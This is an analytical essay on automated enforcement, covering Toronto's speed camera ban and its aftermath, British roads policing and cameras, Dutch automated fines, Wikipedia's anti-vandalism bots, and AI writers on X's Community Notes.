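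In October 2025, when a ban already looked likely, the city tried to make the scheme less irritating. It planned larger warning signs and a rule that no driver would get a second ticket from the same camera within seven days, so that drivers would learn of the first ticket before getting another. It also planned a trial in which the cameras would operate only from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays, which would have cut the value of fines by about $24.3 million a year. The trial was due to start on 15 November, but Ontario's legislature passed the ban on 30 October, and it took effect on 14 November.

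### Speeds and deaths after the ban

The City of Toronto's main study of the aftermath, *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (June 2026), compared speeds at 104 former camera sites with speeds from when the cameras were running. ASE stands for automated speed enforcement. City staff measured speeds for three days at each site, some in autumn 2025 and others in spring 2026. The two sets of readings came from different equipment, but a check at sites with both types found an overall difference of less than 1 km/h.

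The study's main measure is the 85th percentile speed, the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below when traffic is flowing freely. Engineers use it because it describes the faster drivers without depending on a few extreme cases. It rose by an average of 4.8 km/h after the cameras were removed. Speeds increased at 101 of the 104 sites, according to CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026).

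| Speed limit | Sites | Speeding, with cameras | Speeding, after the ban | 11 km/h or more over, with cameras | 11 km/h or more over, after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 37.5% | 71.1% | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 19.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 15.9% | 41.5% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 20.4% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, later wrongly claimed a "four hundred per cent increase in speeds". The share of drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by 380%, but only from 0.6% to 2.9%.

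The evidence on deaths is much weaker. From December to May, the city counted 25 fatal collisions in 2021–22, 16 in 2022–23, 21 in 2023–24, 17 in 2024–25 and 25 in 2025–26. Cameras were running in every period except the last, which had the same total as 2021–22. If Toronto averages about 20 fatal collisions in those six months, chance alone would produce 25 or more roughly one year in six. Only two of the latest 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. City staff warned that the numbers vary a lot from year to year and that it would take longer to measure the effect of the ban.

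Some news coverage was less cautious. CP24's article gave the totals for three earlier periods but omitted 2021–22, so the latest figure looked unprecedented. Chow said that 40 people had died on the city's roads in 2026 by mid-November, an increase. But 2025 had ended with the fewest deaths and serious injuries since Toronto adopted Vision Zero, its plan to eliminate both, and a year that good is often followed by a worse one regardless of policy.

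### Worse than before the cameras?

The June 2026 study can't show erosion, because it has no speeds from before the cameras. SickKids has speeds from before, during and after for 39 sites, because the early cameras moved around the city and researchers could measure speeds again 28 to 45 days after one had left. Adding up the evaluation's speed bands gives these shares of drivers over the limit:

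| Speed limit | Sites | Before | During | After | Improvement that persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8 | 64.2% | 42.6% | 52.5% | 54% |
| 40 km/h | 26 | 48.1% | 29.2% | 42.6% | 29% |
| 50 km/h | 5 | 52.2% | 27.6% | 47.9% | 17% |

The last column shows the improvement that remained after the camera was removed as a share of the improvement while it was there. On 30 km/h roads, for example, that is (64.2 − 52.5) ÷ (64.2 − 42.6), or a little over half. The share was higher for serious speeding (at least 11 km/h over the limit), at 66% on 30 km/h roads, 59% on 40 km/h roads and 30% on 50 km/h roads.

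Unlike the late parents in Haifa, drivers on all three kinds of road ended up behaving no worse than they had before the cameras. These sites therefore show no sign that the cameras crowded out drivers' own restraint, at least within the first six weeks.

It is less clear that the cameras built a habit. When the city removed a camera from one street, it set it up on another in the same ward, so drivers still had reason to be careful, and deterrence may explain some of the lasting drop in speeding. A wider trend could also explain part of the drop. At 44 sites where ticketing had not yet begun, speeding on 40 km/h roads had already fallen slightly, although warnings about the coming cameras may have caused that. The samples for 30 and 50 km/h roads are also tiny, and the measurements date from the pandemic.

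The ban removed the threat of a camera everywhere, which makes it a better test of habit. Only rough comparisons between the two studies are available. SickKids estimated that the cameras had cut the 85th percentile speed by 7.4 km/h. After the ban it rose by 4.8 km/h, which suggests that about a third of the improvement remained. Before the cameras, in SickKids' larger sample, 52% of drivers were speeding on 40 km/h roads and 58% on roads with limits of 50 km/h or more. After the ban, the figures were 39% and 42%.

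On 30 km/h roads, by contrast, speeding was more common after the ban, at 71% of drivers, than before the cameras, at about 60%. The cameras may have eroded drivers' self-restraint, but the two studies did not cover the same set of streets, and the later figure comes from just 13 sites. Lower speed limits could also explain the difference, since the same traffic breaks a 30 km/h limit more often than a 40 km/h one, and the city had lowered the limit at some camera sites. Toronto could probably settle the question by comparing its new readings with older ones from the same streets, because SickKids had pre-camera data for 204 of its 250 sites.

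Later figures from Parkside Drive raise the possibility that drivers' restraint was still wearing off. Wilson (2026), in *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%*, reports that a roadside speed display recorded 3,675 vehicles travelling at 60 km/h or more in July 2026, up from 556 in July 2025. Data published in May had shown a rise of more than 200%. However, these counts come from one notorious street and are not adjusted for changes in traffic.

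### Officers and crossing guards who depended on fines

Toronto used speed camera fines to pay for some of its human enforcers. The fines covered 18 traffic police officers, at $3.9 million a year, and 911 school crossing guards, at $31.2 million. The day before the cameras were turned off, the city council was asking the province to reimburse it for both, and Chow warned that around 1,000 jobs could be lost without the revenue, according to CP24 (2025).

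The city said the fines were meant to change behaviour, not to raise money. But even without a ban, if every driver had obeyed the limit, there would have been no fine revenue to pay the officers and guards. A community that funds human enforcement this way can keep people on the street only as long as its cameras keep catching offenders.

The officers stayed after the cameras were removed. They appear to belong to the police force's Vision Zero Enforcement Team, which costs the same $3.9 million a year. The transport department's operating budget was funding the team, according to the City of Toronto's *Updates on Vision Zero Road Safety Initiatives* (June 2026). Funding for the crossing guards was less secure. Ontario set up a one-time fund of $210 million for its cities and gave Toronto about $10.6 million of it as interim support, less than a third of what the officers and guards cost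 each year. In November 2026, Chow was still saying that the province had not provided the money it had promised for guards.

Even with its funding intact, the team could not replace the cameras. It issued about 14,500 speeding tickets in 2025, while the cameras issued 628,165 before they were switched off, according to figures in *One more sign should do it…* (Marshall, 2026). The team also deals with drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, and wrote almost 42,000 tickets of all kinds. Even if all of them had been for speeding, the city would have needed about 15 such teams to match the cameras. The city might not need that many tickets, since a visible patrol car can deter drivers without stopping any. But when the council asked what extra officers the police could send to school zones, the police replied that they had no spare capacity or funding for traffic safety.

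Toronto was therefore weak in organisational means, because it could not put enough trained people on the road in a reasonable time. Determining whether the cameras caused this would require staffing figures from before 2020. Roads policing has shrunk in other places too, and Toronto's police may never have been able to watch hundreds of school zones.

City and police staff proposed spending part of the provincial fund on overtime and extra patrols by the existing team. In September, the Toronto Police Service (2026) announced a back-to-school campaign with strict enforcement in school zones. A seasonal campaign provides much less monitoring than the cameras, which ran around the clock.

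### Speed humps instead

The province wanted cities to rebuild their roads. The February edition of the City of Toronto's *Updates on Vision Zero Road Safety Initiatives* (2026) puts the cost of speed humps on every suitable road in the city's school zones at about $52 million, or some 13,000 humps at roughly $4,000 each. The city installed about 700 humps and similar devices in 2025, and staff estimated that the job would take 13 years even at a somewhat faster pace. According to Now Toronto, Ford replied that it could be done in months.

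Besides the limits set by money and speed of work, the city does not allow humps on arterials, the main through roads, because drivers might brake suddenly or swerve. Arterials make up about 244 km of the roads in school zones. A hump, like a speed limiter, restricts drivers even in an emergency, and Chow also objected that humps on these roads would delay fire engines and ambulances.

Humps have the advantage over cameras in other respects. Ontario's transport minister, Prabmeet Sarkaria, argued that nobody can speed over one, and a hump needs no officers, tickets or revenue from offenders. Residents who campaign for safer streets largely agree. In *Why experts, advocates say Toronto speeding surge after camera removal* (Wilson, 2026), Faraz Gholizadeh of the group Safe Parkside said that road design was the most effective way to reduce speeding and that cameras were useful but not a permanent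 solution.

By November 2026 the city had built more than 20 protected crossings that year and changed 75 traffic lights to give pedestrians a head start. The province had also sent large new speed-limit signs, but they were too big for the city's poles.

The cameras had shaped the city's rules as well as its budget. Speeding fines double in community safety zones, and police can enforce them without cameras. But since 2023, Toronto's procedure for creating these zones away from schools had included checking whether the site suited a camera. After the ban, staff recommended suspending the procedure until they could determine how well the zones worked without cameras, and they expected to propose a new one in 2027. This is a small example of how an institution can adapt to a machine and then have trouble using its older powers without it.

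### Who decided

The province clearly kept political control over the cameras, and automation did not make enforcement hard to withdraw in this case. Ford was threatening a ban by mid-September 2025, and the cameras were off within two months. The contract was not an obstacle either, since the city said its agreement with the supplier already covered removal at no extra cost to taxpayers.

The city council had much less control. It had expanded the camera scheme, was about to soften it and wanted to keep it. But Toronto's powers come from provincial law, and city staff advised that the province could always limit or override them. Ontario has used the same power over the city's bike lanes, so the council's weak position was not a result of automation.

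It is also unclear which decision the public wanted. In a Canadian Automobile Association survey that the city cited before the ban, 73% of respondents supported cameras in targeted areas. In a poll of 2,000 Ontarians at the time of the ban, 50% preferred less punitive measures and 33% preferred cameras, according to Toronto Life. In another poll a year later, two-thirds of Torontonians agreed that there should be more cameras. The questions differed too much to show that opinion had changed. In June 2026, Chow called for the cameras to return to school and community safety zones, and in November she suggested starting with the big arterial roads that can't have speed humps. Ford was still calling the cameras cash grabs in September, and the ban was still in force after a year.

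## Traffic officers after cameras in Britain and the Netherlands

Toronto's police had no officers to spare for school zones after the cameras were removed, but without older staffing figures nobody can tell whether the cameras were the reason. England and Wales have about twenty years of figures, which show that the number of traffic officers fell as cameras caught more drivers. It is harder to say whether the cameras caused the decline, because police budgets shrank after 2010 and forces might have cut traffic officers anyway.

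### Twenty years of falling numbers

The number of specialist roads officers in the 43 police forces of England and Wales fell from 7,104 in 2005 to 4,356 in 2014, according to a parliamentary report cited by the campaign group Cycling UK (2016). Their share of all officers fell from 5% to 3.4%. *Traffic police numbers cut by 1,279 officers in five years*, from the motoring company RAC, reports 5,635 officers in March 2010.

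The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, changed how it classifies officers' roles in 2015, so later figures form a separate series. Traffic units had 5,005 officers that year, according to RAC's *Number of roads policing officers falls by more than 1,000 in 10 years*, and 3,765 by March 2026, according to Police Professional's *Traffic officer numbers fall to lowest level in at least a decade* (2026). The last column of the table comes from the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026).

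| Period | Dedicated roads officers | Change | Police workforce as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2010 | 7,104 to 5,635 | −21% | Growing |
| 2010 to 2014 | 5,635 to 4,356 | −23% | Shrinking |
| 2015 to 2026 | 5,005 to 3,765 | −25% | Shrinking until 2017, then growing until 2024 |

Over roughly the same years, cameras took over almost all speed enforcement. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) counts 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, leaving out London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), which keeps its records differently. Cameras detected 98% of them, so officers caught only about 50,000 speeding drivers. The published growth rates imply a 2011 total of about 1.43 million. Recorded speeding therefore rose by about 77% while traffic grew by 11%. The difference probably reflects changes in enforcement more than changes in how people drove.

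Cameras still need people to handle the cases they produce. Forces outside the Metropolitan Police cancelled 490,272 cases in 2024, 60% more than in 2019. Some were cancelled because the police could not identify the driver, and others because they did not reach court within the six-month limit, which some forces blamed on a shortage of court time.

### Offences that cameras mostly miss

Defenders of automation expect it to free officers for harder work. In 2006, a committee of British MPs warned against replacing traffic police with cameras. According to *MPs say speed cameras must not replace traffic police*, ministers replied that technology let officers concentrate on tasks that needed their skills. If officers had done so on a large scale, enforcement of other traffic laws should have grown.

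Outside London's Metropolitan Police area, recorded motoring offences other than speeding fell by 40%, from 663,528 in 2011 to 398,596 in 2024. These figures cover offences that police can settle with a fixed penalty, such as driving without a seat belt or using a phone at the wheel, but not drink driving. The 2024 figure includes careless driving, for which police could not issue fixed penalties until 2013. Without careless driving, the fall is about 47%.

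Breath tests for alcohol fell further. The previous edition of the same statistics, the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2024), gives a peak of 647,380 tests in 2009 for the 37 forces with complete records. All 43 forces carried out only 276,914 in 2023, so the 37 must have cut their testing by more than 57%. The 2024 figures cover just 26 forces, which carried out almost the same number of tests as the year before. Some of those forces said they had fewer roads officers available for testing.

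Other figures make the decline look worse than it was. *Roads Policing* (2020), a report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, gives a 25% fall in breath tests between 2015 and 2018. But the Met supplied no totals from January 2017 to June 2022, so part of that fall may be a gap in the records. The inspectorate also found that fixed penalties for using a handheld phone fell by 76% between 2011 and 2017. That figure excludes drivers who took a retraining course instead, and the share of offenders doing so rose from 14% to 46% between 2011 and 2014. In the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence*, a police superintendent told MPs that roads policing had become much more educational. The 40% fall in offences other than speeding is more reliable, because that count includes courses and court cases.

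In 2016, MPs doubted that better driving explained the fall in recorded offences, because offences of causing death by bad driving, which police always record, had not fallen along with the rest. The inspectorate also pointed to a possible sign of more drink driving: the share of breath tests that drivers failed or refused rose from 11.9% in 2015 to 15.2% in 2018. That evidence is weaker, because police who test fewer people may be choosing more obvious suspects. The failure rate is also lowest in December, when annual campaigns lead to the most tests.

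### Cameras or cuts?

Austerity is the obvious rival explanation, and the inspectorate largely accepted it, finding that the staffing cuts were driven by financial constraints and a belief that roads units should lose their "fair share". But roads policing lost much more than that. Spending on it fell by about 34% in real terms between 2012/13 and 2019/20, while total police spending fell by about 6%. If roads policing had shrunk in line with the rest of the police between 2005 and 2014, it would have lost about 700 officers instead of 2,748.

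The timing is an even bigger problem for the austerity explanation. More than half of those 2,748 officers had gone by March 2010, while the police workforce was still growing. Autocar's *MPs to call for more traffic police* reports an earlier fall of 21% between 1999 and 2004, although ministers said at the time that numbers had risen since 2002. The number of roads officers also kept falling after funding began to rise again. The central government grant to police forces rose by 8% in real terms between 2015/16 and 2024/25, according to the Institute for Government, and the total number of police officers reached a record in 2024. Austerity probably sped up the decline in roads officers, but it can't explain why the decline began so early or lasted so long.

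The fall in breath tests fits the austerity explanation better. Tests peaked in 2009, even though forces already had far fewer roads officers than in 2005, presumably because ordinary patrol officers were doing many of them. Testing then fell as forces shrank overall, but it had not recovered by 2023, despite years of new recruitment.

Cameras are a possible explanation, but so is a change in priorities. When the inspectorate reviewed the 43 forces' official plans, only 19 listed roads policing or road safety as a priority. One elected police commissioner had left roads out because they were "not aware of anything that made us worry about it", although more than 100 people had died on the area's roads in about four years. Some forces had given roads officers so many other duties that they spent only a fifth of their time on traffic. Road deaths had also fallen substantially by 2010, which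 may have made the work seem less urgent.

Some evidence suggests that cameras competed with officers for money. Autocar, covering the MPs' 2006 inquiry, reported that many forces were spending income from fines on more cameras instead of more traffic officers. In Parallel Parliament's *Road Traffic Law Enforcement Debate* (2017), the chair of the Transport Committee described a growing reliance on technology rather than specialist officers. A force that issues record numbers of speeding tickets may also find it easier to overlook how little else it does on the roads. But the inspectorate did not mention cameras when it explained the staffing cuts, and a shortage of officers could instead have led forces to buy cameras.

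National totals can't show whether cameras led forces to cut traffic officers. A better test would be whether, among forces with similar budgets, those that expanded their cameras most later cut the most officers. The size of the cuts varied widely between forces. Devon and Cornwall cut its traffic officers by 76% between 2010 and 2014, from 239 to 57, while the national fall was 23%. The comparison would need records of cameras, staff and spending in each force from the 1990s onwards, and even then it couldn't easily show whether a chief constable would have kept the officers without cameras.

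### What officers forgot

The inspectorate visited seven forces in late 2019 and found that they had lost skills as well as posts. Forces had saved money by not replacing experienced officers who retired or moved, and several had trained no successors to deal with lorries. Lorries are involved in 28% of collisions causing death or serious injury on motorways and trunk roads, but one group of officers joked that they "only stop vehicles we can see over". Officers in one roads unit had served for about two and a half years on average. Elsewhere, new recruits often finished their two-year probation without ever making a drink-driving arrest.

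This is good evidence that officers lose skills they don't practise, and the worry about automation starts from that claim. But no machine had taken over lorry inspections or drink-driving arrests. If cameras contributed, they did so indirectly, by making it easier for forces to let the units with these skills run down.

One force recognised that its local officers had lost most of their roads policing skills, and it began to rebuild a specialist unit it had disbanded. The first increase in staff was modest, and the area's police commissioner admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what the unit would need to be effective.

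Automation can also give officers more to do. West Midlands Police, which the inspectorate praised, used number-plate cameras to plot the regular routes of repeat offenders so that patrols could intercept them. But good analysis did not guarantee much roadside work. In 2024, the force carried out two breath tests per 1,000 residents, the lowest rate among the 26 forces with comparable data. By July 2026 the Met, the inspectorate's other good example, was considering disbanding its roads command to save money, according to Police Professional's *MPS considers restructuring roads policing unit amid budget pressures* (2026).

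Ordinary people were often willing to help. In community speedwatch schemes, residents take part in speed checks that aim to educate drivers more than to prosecute them. In one area, an agreement with the partnership that ran the mobile cameras barred speedwatch groups from the roads where it used them. Automated enforcement displaced residents' efforts there because of this agreement, not because people had lost the habit. Operation Snap, which lets the public send the police dashcam footage of bad driving, attracted more submissions than some forces had the staff to process. Some forces failed to notify the vehicle's keeper within the usual 14 days, after which a conviction is normally impossible.

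### The Dutch fine and the people who write its rules

The Dutch system described earlier issues fines without an official's decision. The collection agency sends the fine to the registered keeper and, unlike the British police, does not need to find out who was driving. The keeper can appeal to the prosecutor and, if that fails, to a subdistrict court.

Bovens and Zouridis used the Dutch fines to illustrate a wider change in how governments apply rules to individuals. They started from "street-level bureaucracy", a term that the political scientist Michael Lipsky made famous, in which officials such as patrol officers meet citizens and decide their cases. In a "screen-level bureaucracy", officials still handle individual cases, but at a computer that presents standard questions and guides the answer. In a "system-level bureaucracy", the software decides cases. The remaining staff build and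 maintain it, manage the process, or deal with questions and complaints from the public.

Automated enforcement still requires human judgment, because statutes rarely specify every detail the software needs, such as how much to allow for measurement error or which vehicles to exempt. Lawyers and software designers decide these details, and Bovens and Zouridis worried that these people were in effect making law without the scrutiny that legislators and judges face.

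In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue more broadly that AI moves discretion between the levels of an organisation rather than simply increasing or reducing it. Their paper is mainly conceptual, and the research they review suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task. One study they cite, by Jorna and Wagenaar, found that computer systems for allocating subsidies in the Netherlands recorded what social workers had decided but not how much discretion they had used. An agency with such records would struggle to notice if its staff had stopped exercising judgment.

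In Britain, whoever positions the cameras now has much of the discretion over speeding that patrol officers once had. In most areas that is a partnership between the police and other bodies, such as local councils. Government guidance on choosing sites is advisory, and the inspectorate was told that some locations had been picked because they were "good hunting grounds" rather than for their history of collisions. The fines go to the Treasury, but when the inspectorate reported, forces could claim back £45 for each driver who took a retraining course. That money is supposed to cover costs, and the police may spend any surplus on "policing the road". About 1.5 million drivers outside the Met took a course in 2024.

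These courses preserve some of the leniency that roadside warnings used to offer. But an officer could consider a driver's attitude or reasons, whereas a driver can take a course only once every three years for the same offence, however good the excuse.

### The case for losing roadside discretion

It may be good that officers decide fewer speeding cases. The American studies described earlier found that officers treated minority drivers more harshly, while camera tickets in Chicago showed a much smaller racial gap. A fixed Dutch fine is the same for every driver, whatever the excuse. The American studies did not measure British or Dutch policing, so they show how discretion can go wrong but not how often it does in either country.

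Cameras also reduce this bias only for the offences they can detect. An officer still has to stop a driver suspected of drinking, and chooses which cars to pull over. In some of the forces the inspectorate visited, officers set their own priorities with little analysis or direction, so bias could easily go unnoticed.

Designers and camera partnerships can also be unfair, and on a larger scale, because a badly chosen site affects everyone who drives past it. But their choices are easier to check. A resident can compare a map of cameras with a list of collisions to see whether the sites make sense, while bias in officers' roadside decisions is hard to detect without data on thousands of drivers.

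## Volunteer moderation on Wikipedia and X

Volunteers on Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia, write most of their own rules, enforce them and decide which automated tools to allow, whereas British speedwatch volunteers help to enforce a law that Parliament wrote. On most large platforms, company staff and software do this work. If automation makes people less willing or able to enforce their own norms, Wikipedia is a good place to look for that effect, especially as its most active enforcement bot has broken down several times.

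### How the bot decides

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and the change appears immediately. Anyone who objects can revert it, which restores the earlier version. In 2006, a coordinated group began adding references to Squidward, a cartoon character, across the site. An administrator responded by writing the first bot for fighting vandalism, according to Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*.

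Early bots looked for blacklisted words and other simple signs. They caught only about 5% to 10% of vandalism and reverted quite a few innocent edits, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. ClueBot NG, their most active successor, uses a neural network that learns from edits people have already classified as good or bad. It scores how likely each new edit is to be vandalism. If the score passes a threshold, the bot reverts the edit and leaves a warning on the editor's message page. It carries out all three steps of enforcement, typically within five seconds.

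Wikipedia's volunteers limit what the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG may do. Their Bot Approvals Group does not let bots revert a larger share of legitimate edits than people do. *The use of software tools and autonomous bots against vandalism* (De Laat, 2015) puts the human error rate at about one in 400 and ClueBot NG's at no more than one in 1,000. The bot's threshold for reverting edits is so cautious that it leaves many alone even when they are probably vandalism.

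People review those edits, many of them using programs such as Huggle and STiki, which put the most suspicious edits at the top of a queue. A volunteer only has to accept or revert each edit, but the decision can still require some knowledge. When de Laat patrolled the site himself, he reverted an unexplained deletion of several paragraphs, then discovered that editors had agreed on it beforehand. He had to apologise and undo his revert.

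Exactly how much work the bots took over is unclear. De Laat cites an estimate that they removed half of all vandalism, but his other figures imply a smaller share for ClueBot NG. It reverted about one edit a minute, or 1,440 a day, while English-language Wikipedia received around 9,000 malicious edits a day. On either estimate, volunteers still had many chances to practise moderating.

Software that only sorts edits may save more labour than the bot does. *ORES* (2019), which describes a scoring service for Wikipedia, estimates that checking all 290,000 daily edits across every language would take 483 hours, even at ten edits a minute. Scoring can cut the number of edits people need to check by 90%, which would reduce the number of volunteers needed from 240 to 24, each working two hours a day.

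### Four outages in 2011

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments and found that the median time to revert a bad edit nearly doubled. Volunteers reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually caught up.

Volunteers did not revert vandalism as quickly as the bot. *Recent research* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, reports that bots made most of their reverts within a minute of the edit, and that no other tool made these early reverts during the outages. Vandalism therefore stayed visible for longer, but not permanently.

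This is a good result for organisational means. Toronto's police had no spare officers when the speed cameras were removed, but Wikipedia found enough people within days without hiring anyone. One reason is that its volunteers were already patrolling alongside the bot. Another is that Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so a volunteer can completely undo damage a day later, whereas a police officer who arrives a day late can do nothing about a speeding driver.

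However, the outages are a weak test of whether people lose skills. ClueBot NG was new, so volunteers had had little time to get out of practice. Only the bot failed, and people could still use other software to find suspicious edits. The estimate in *ORES* suggests that patrolling would have taken about ten times as much labour if all the scoring software had failed. The outages also don't test for erosion, because they are compared with periods when the bot was running, not with the time before it existed.

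The reserve of experienced patrollers may also have been small. By 2015, Huggle and STiki each had about 800 trusted users with permission to use them, but de Laat reports that only 10% to 20% of people who obtained such tools used them actively over a longer period. That would be 80 to 160 people for each tool. A long outage would be harder to handle today, since many patrollers have presumably never worked without the bot.

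De Laat argues that if bots take over patrolling, people will lose the skills of a good patroller, such as forgiving clumsy mistakes and explaining the rules. He did not measure any loss, but he found that users of STiki, a patrolling tool, judged anywhere from 5% to 90% of the edits they checked to be vandalism. Since users could not choose which edits they were shown, some were probably applying very different standards. STiki also published daily rankings of its users, which de Laat thinks encouraged people to treat patrolling as a game. Without similar figures on vandalism judgments from before these tools, it is impossible to tell whether patrollers' judgment became less consistent.

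### Fewer newcomers

Every volunteer eventually quits, so Wikipedia needs a steady supply of new ones. If automated enforcement drives newcomers away, the site could be short of patrollers years later, even if the volunteers who stay keep their skills.

Halfaker and colleagues found some evidence that this was happening. The number of active editors on English-language Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. To find out whether the site was losing useful people or just vandals, the researchers and several Wikipedia volunteers judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of well-meaning newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session. A year later, 18.2% did. Over the same year, the share still editing at least two months after they started fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and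 it did not recover.

The new tools also made rejection less personal. By custom, an editor who objects to a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert replies. The researchers checked how often established editors replied to newcomers:

| How the edit was reverted | Share of newcomers who got a reply |
|---|---|
| By hand | 67% in 2005, 56% in 2010 |
| With Twinkle, which adds buttons to the ordinary website | 53% |
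| With Rollback, which undoes several edits at once | About 30% |
| With Huggle | 7% |
| By one of the major bots | None |

More than 900 Wikipedia newcomers tried to discuss a reverted edit with a bot that could not answer, so they missed a chance to learn the community's rules from someone who enforced them. Halfaker and colleagues also suspect that tools that only let people accept or reject an edit discouraged them from rewriting clumsy but useful ones.

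But automation probably didn't cause most of the decline. The share of newcomers who stayed had already halved by early 2007, well before ClueBot NG arrived. Tools accounted for none of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers in 2006 and for 40% in 2010.

Even rejection by people and machines together seems too small a cause. Between 2006 and 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had a first-session edit reverted rose by about 12 percentage points. Suppose all these extra people left as a result, and a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed. That would lower the share who stayed by about 3 percentage points, but the actual fall was almost 14. (This calculation leaves out newcomers whose articles were deleted and anyone whose edits were first reverted in a later session, so the true contribution could be larger.)

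The study's estimate of the extra harm from tools is also very imprecise. Being reverted with a tool rather than by hand seemed to cut a well-meaning newcomer's odds of staying by almost 90%, but the margin of error runs from about 3% to 99%. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, tools roughly halved the odds, but that sample included vandals, whose departure presumably helped the site.

Other changes could also have put people off. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors in 2006 to put quality before quantity, and the community tightened its rules on living people after a libel scandal. The typical article edited by a newcomer was also four times as long in 2009 as in 2004, so newcomers had fewer obvious improvements to make. A fall in the quality of newcomers is a less convincing explanation, because the share who meant well was fairly steady from 2006 onwards. Human review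 can discourage people too. Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker found in *Accept, decline, postpone* that newcomers became less productive when volunteers had to approve their draft articles before publication.

Most likely, Wikipedia became stricter for several reasons, and the tools let volunteers apply stricter standards quickly and with little conversation. *ORES* reports an average of 66,000 active editors a month on English-language Wikipedia in 2019, though it may count them differently from the earlier study. This suggests that the decline did not continue until nobody was left to patrol, though it doesn't prove that the community recovered. Organised recruitment now brings in some newcomers. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation's programmes supply about 19% of new active editors on the English-language site.

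### Rules against AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors also seemed to be losing their ability to change its rules. They proposed 348 new policies in 2006 but only 16 in 2011, and Halfaker and colleagues found that editors had become more likely to reject changes to existing rules, particularly changes from newer editors. A mature site may need fewer new rules, but the researchers feared that bots and other tools were making the old ones harder to question.

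Reframetech, a German project on algorithms and the public good, compares Wikipedia's bots to speed bumps, which turn a social consensus into a rule that nobody can escape. The comparison fits Wikipedia's edit filters better, because they can stop an edit from appearing at all. When a bot such as ClueBot NG reverts an edit, a person can restore it, and administrators can switch the bot off.

Volunteers have since shown that they can still make rules when they need to. AI models created a new problem for them by writing fluent articles that may look respectable but contain false claims. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the site's earlier guideline barred editors only from using AI to generate new articles from scratch. Many editors saw that guideline as a placeholder. In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors,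 they extended the ban to AI-written content in existing articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

So Wikipedia's editors kept political control over automation, though 40 people is a tiny fraction of those who must follow the rule. Enforcing it also gives volunteers more work, which Gilbert (2026), who helps to moderate a history forum on Reddit, describes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* as a gruelling new job. She cites estimates that AI writes around 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia but as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteer moderation as one reason for the gap. People also have different motives for posting on a professional networking site, so moderation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the moderators'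 experience suggests that machines don't always leave people with less enforcement to practise, since AI created breaches that they had to learn to recognise.

### AI writers on Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, asks volunteers to correct misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. Users can request a correction, and volunteers write short notes and rate each other's. A note imposes no fine and does not remove the post, so it is close to pure peer disapproval, like the points that players sent each other in Montpellier.

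A simple majority of raters is not enough to publish a note. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, explains that enough people with different perspectives must agree that it is fair and accurate. The algorithm looks for such agreement by modelling each rating roughly like this:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

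X's algorithm chooses the helpfulness scores and viewpoint terms that best fit the ratings people gave. If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the good ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people from opposing camps like it, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, so the helpfulness score rises. X shows the note widely once the score is high enough.

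*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while leaving the ratings to people. X began admitting AI writers that year. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI writer must pass checks on its recent notes before X admits it, and may submit more notes if raters find a larger share of them helpful.

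AI soon became a major contributor. Miller and colleagues, who document the system from the inside, credit it with 86% growth in the number of notes shown widely on X. If people kept writing the same number of successful notes, AI would account for about 46% of the new total. The headline figure in a report listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* is similar, with eight AI bots writing half of the notes. A large AI share therefore does not show that people are writing fewer notes.

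Most of the successful AI notes appeared on posts for which no person had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that AI adds to human work instead of replacing it. But volunteers who expect a bot to deal with a post may not write a note themselves, which would produce the same pattern. A better comparison would check whether the same volunteers wrote less after AI writers arrived than before, on the topics that AI covers most.

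Even a clear fall in the number of notes people write could have several causes. Volunteers may leave X for reasons unrelated to notes, or have less to correct when there is less news. They may also give up because most of their notes never appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which raters judged only 18% of human notes and 13% of AI notes helpful enough to show. But the AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The test's AI writer still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers, so an occasional contributor might reasonably decide to leave the writing to AI.

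People still rate the notes, so they continue to practise judging them even if they write fewer. But AI can produce far more notes than volunteers have time to rate. X has responded by using models to try to show raters only the most promising ones, which gives software some influence over which notes people judge.

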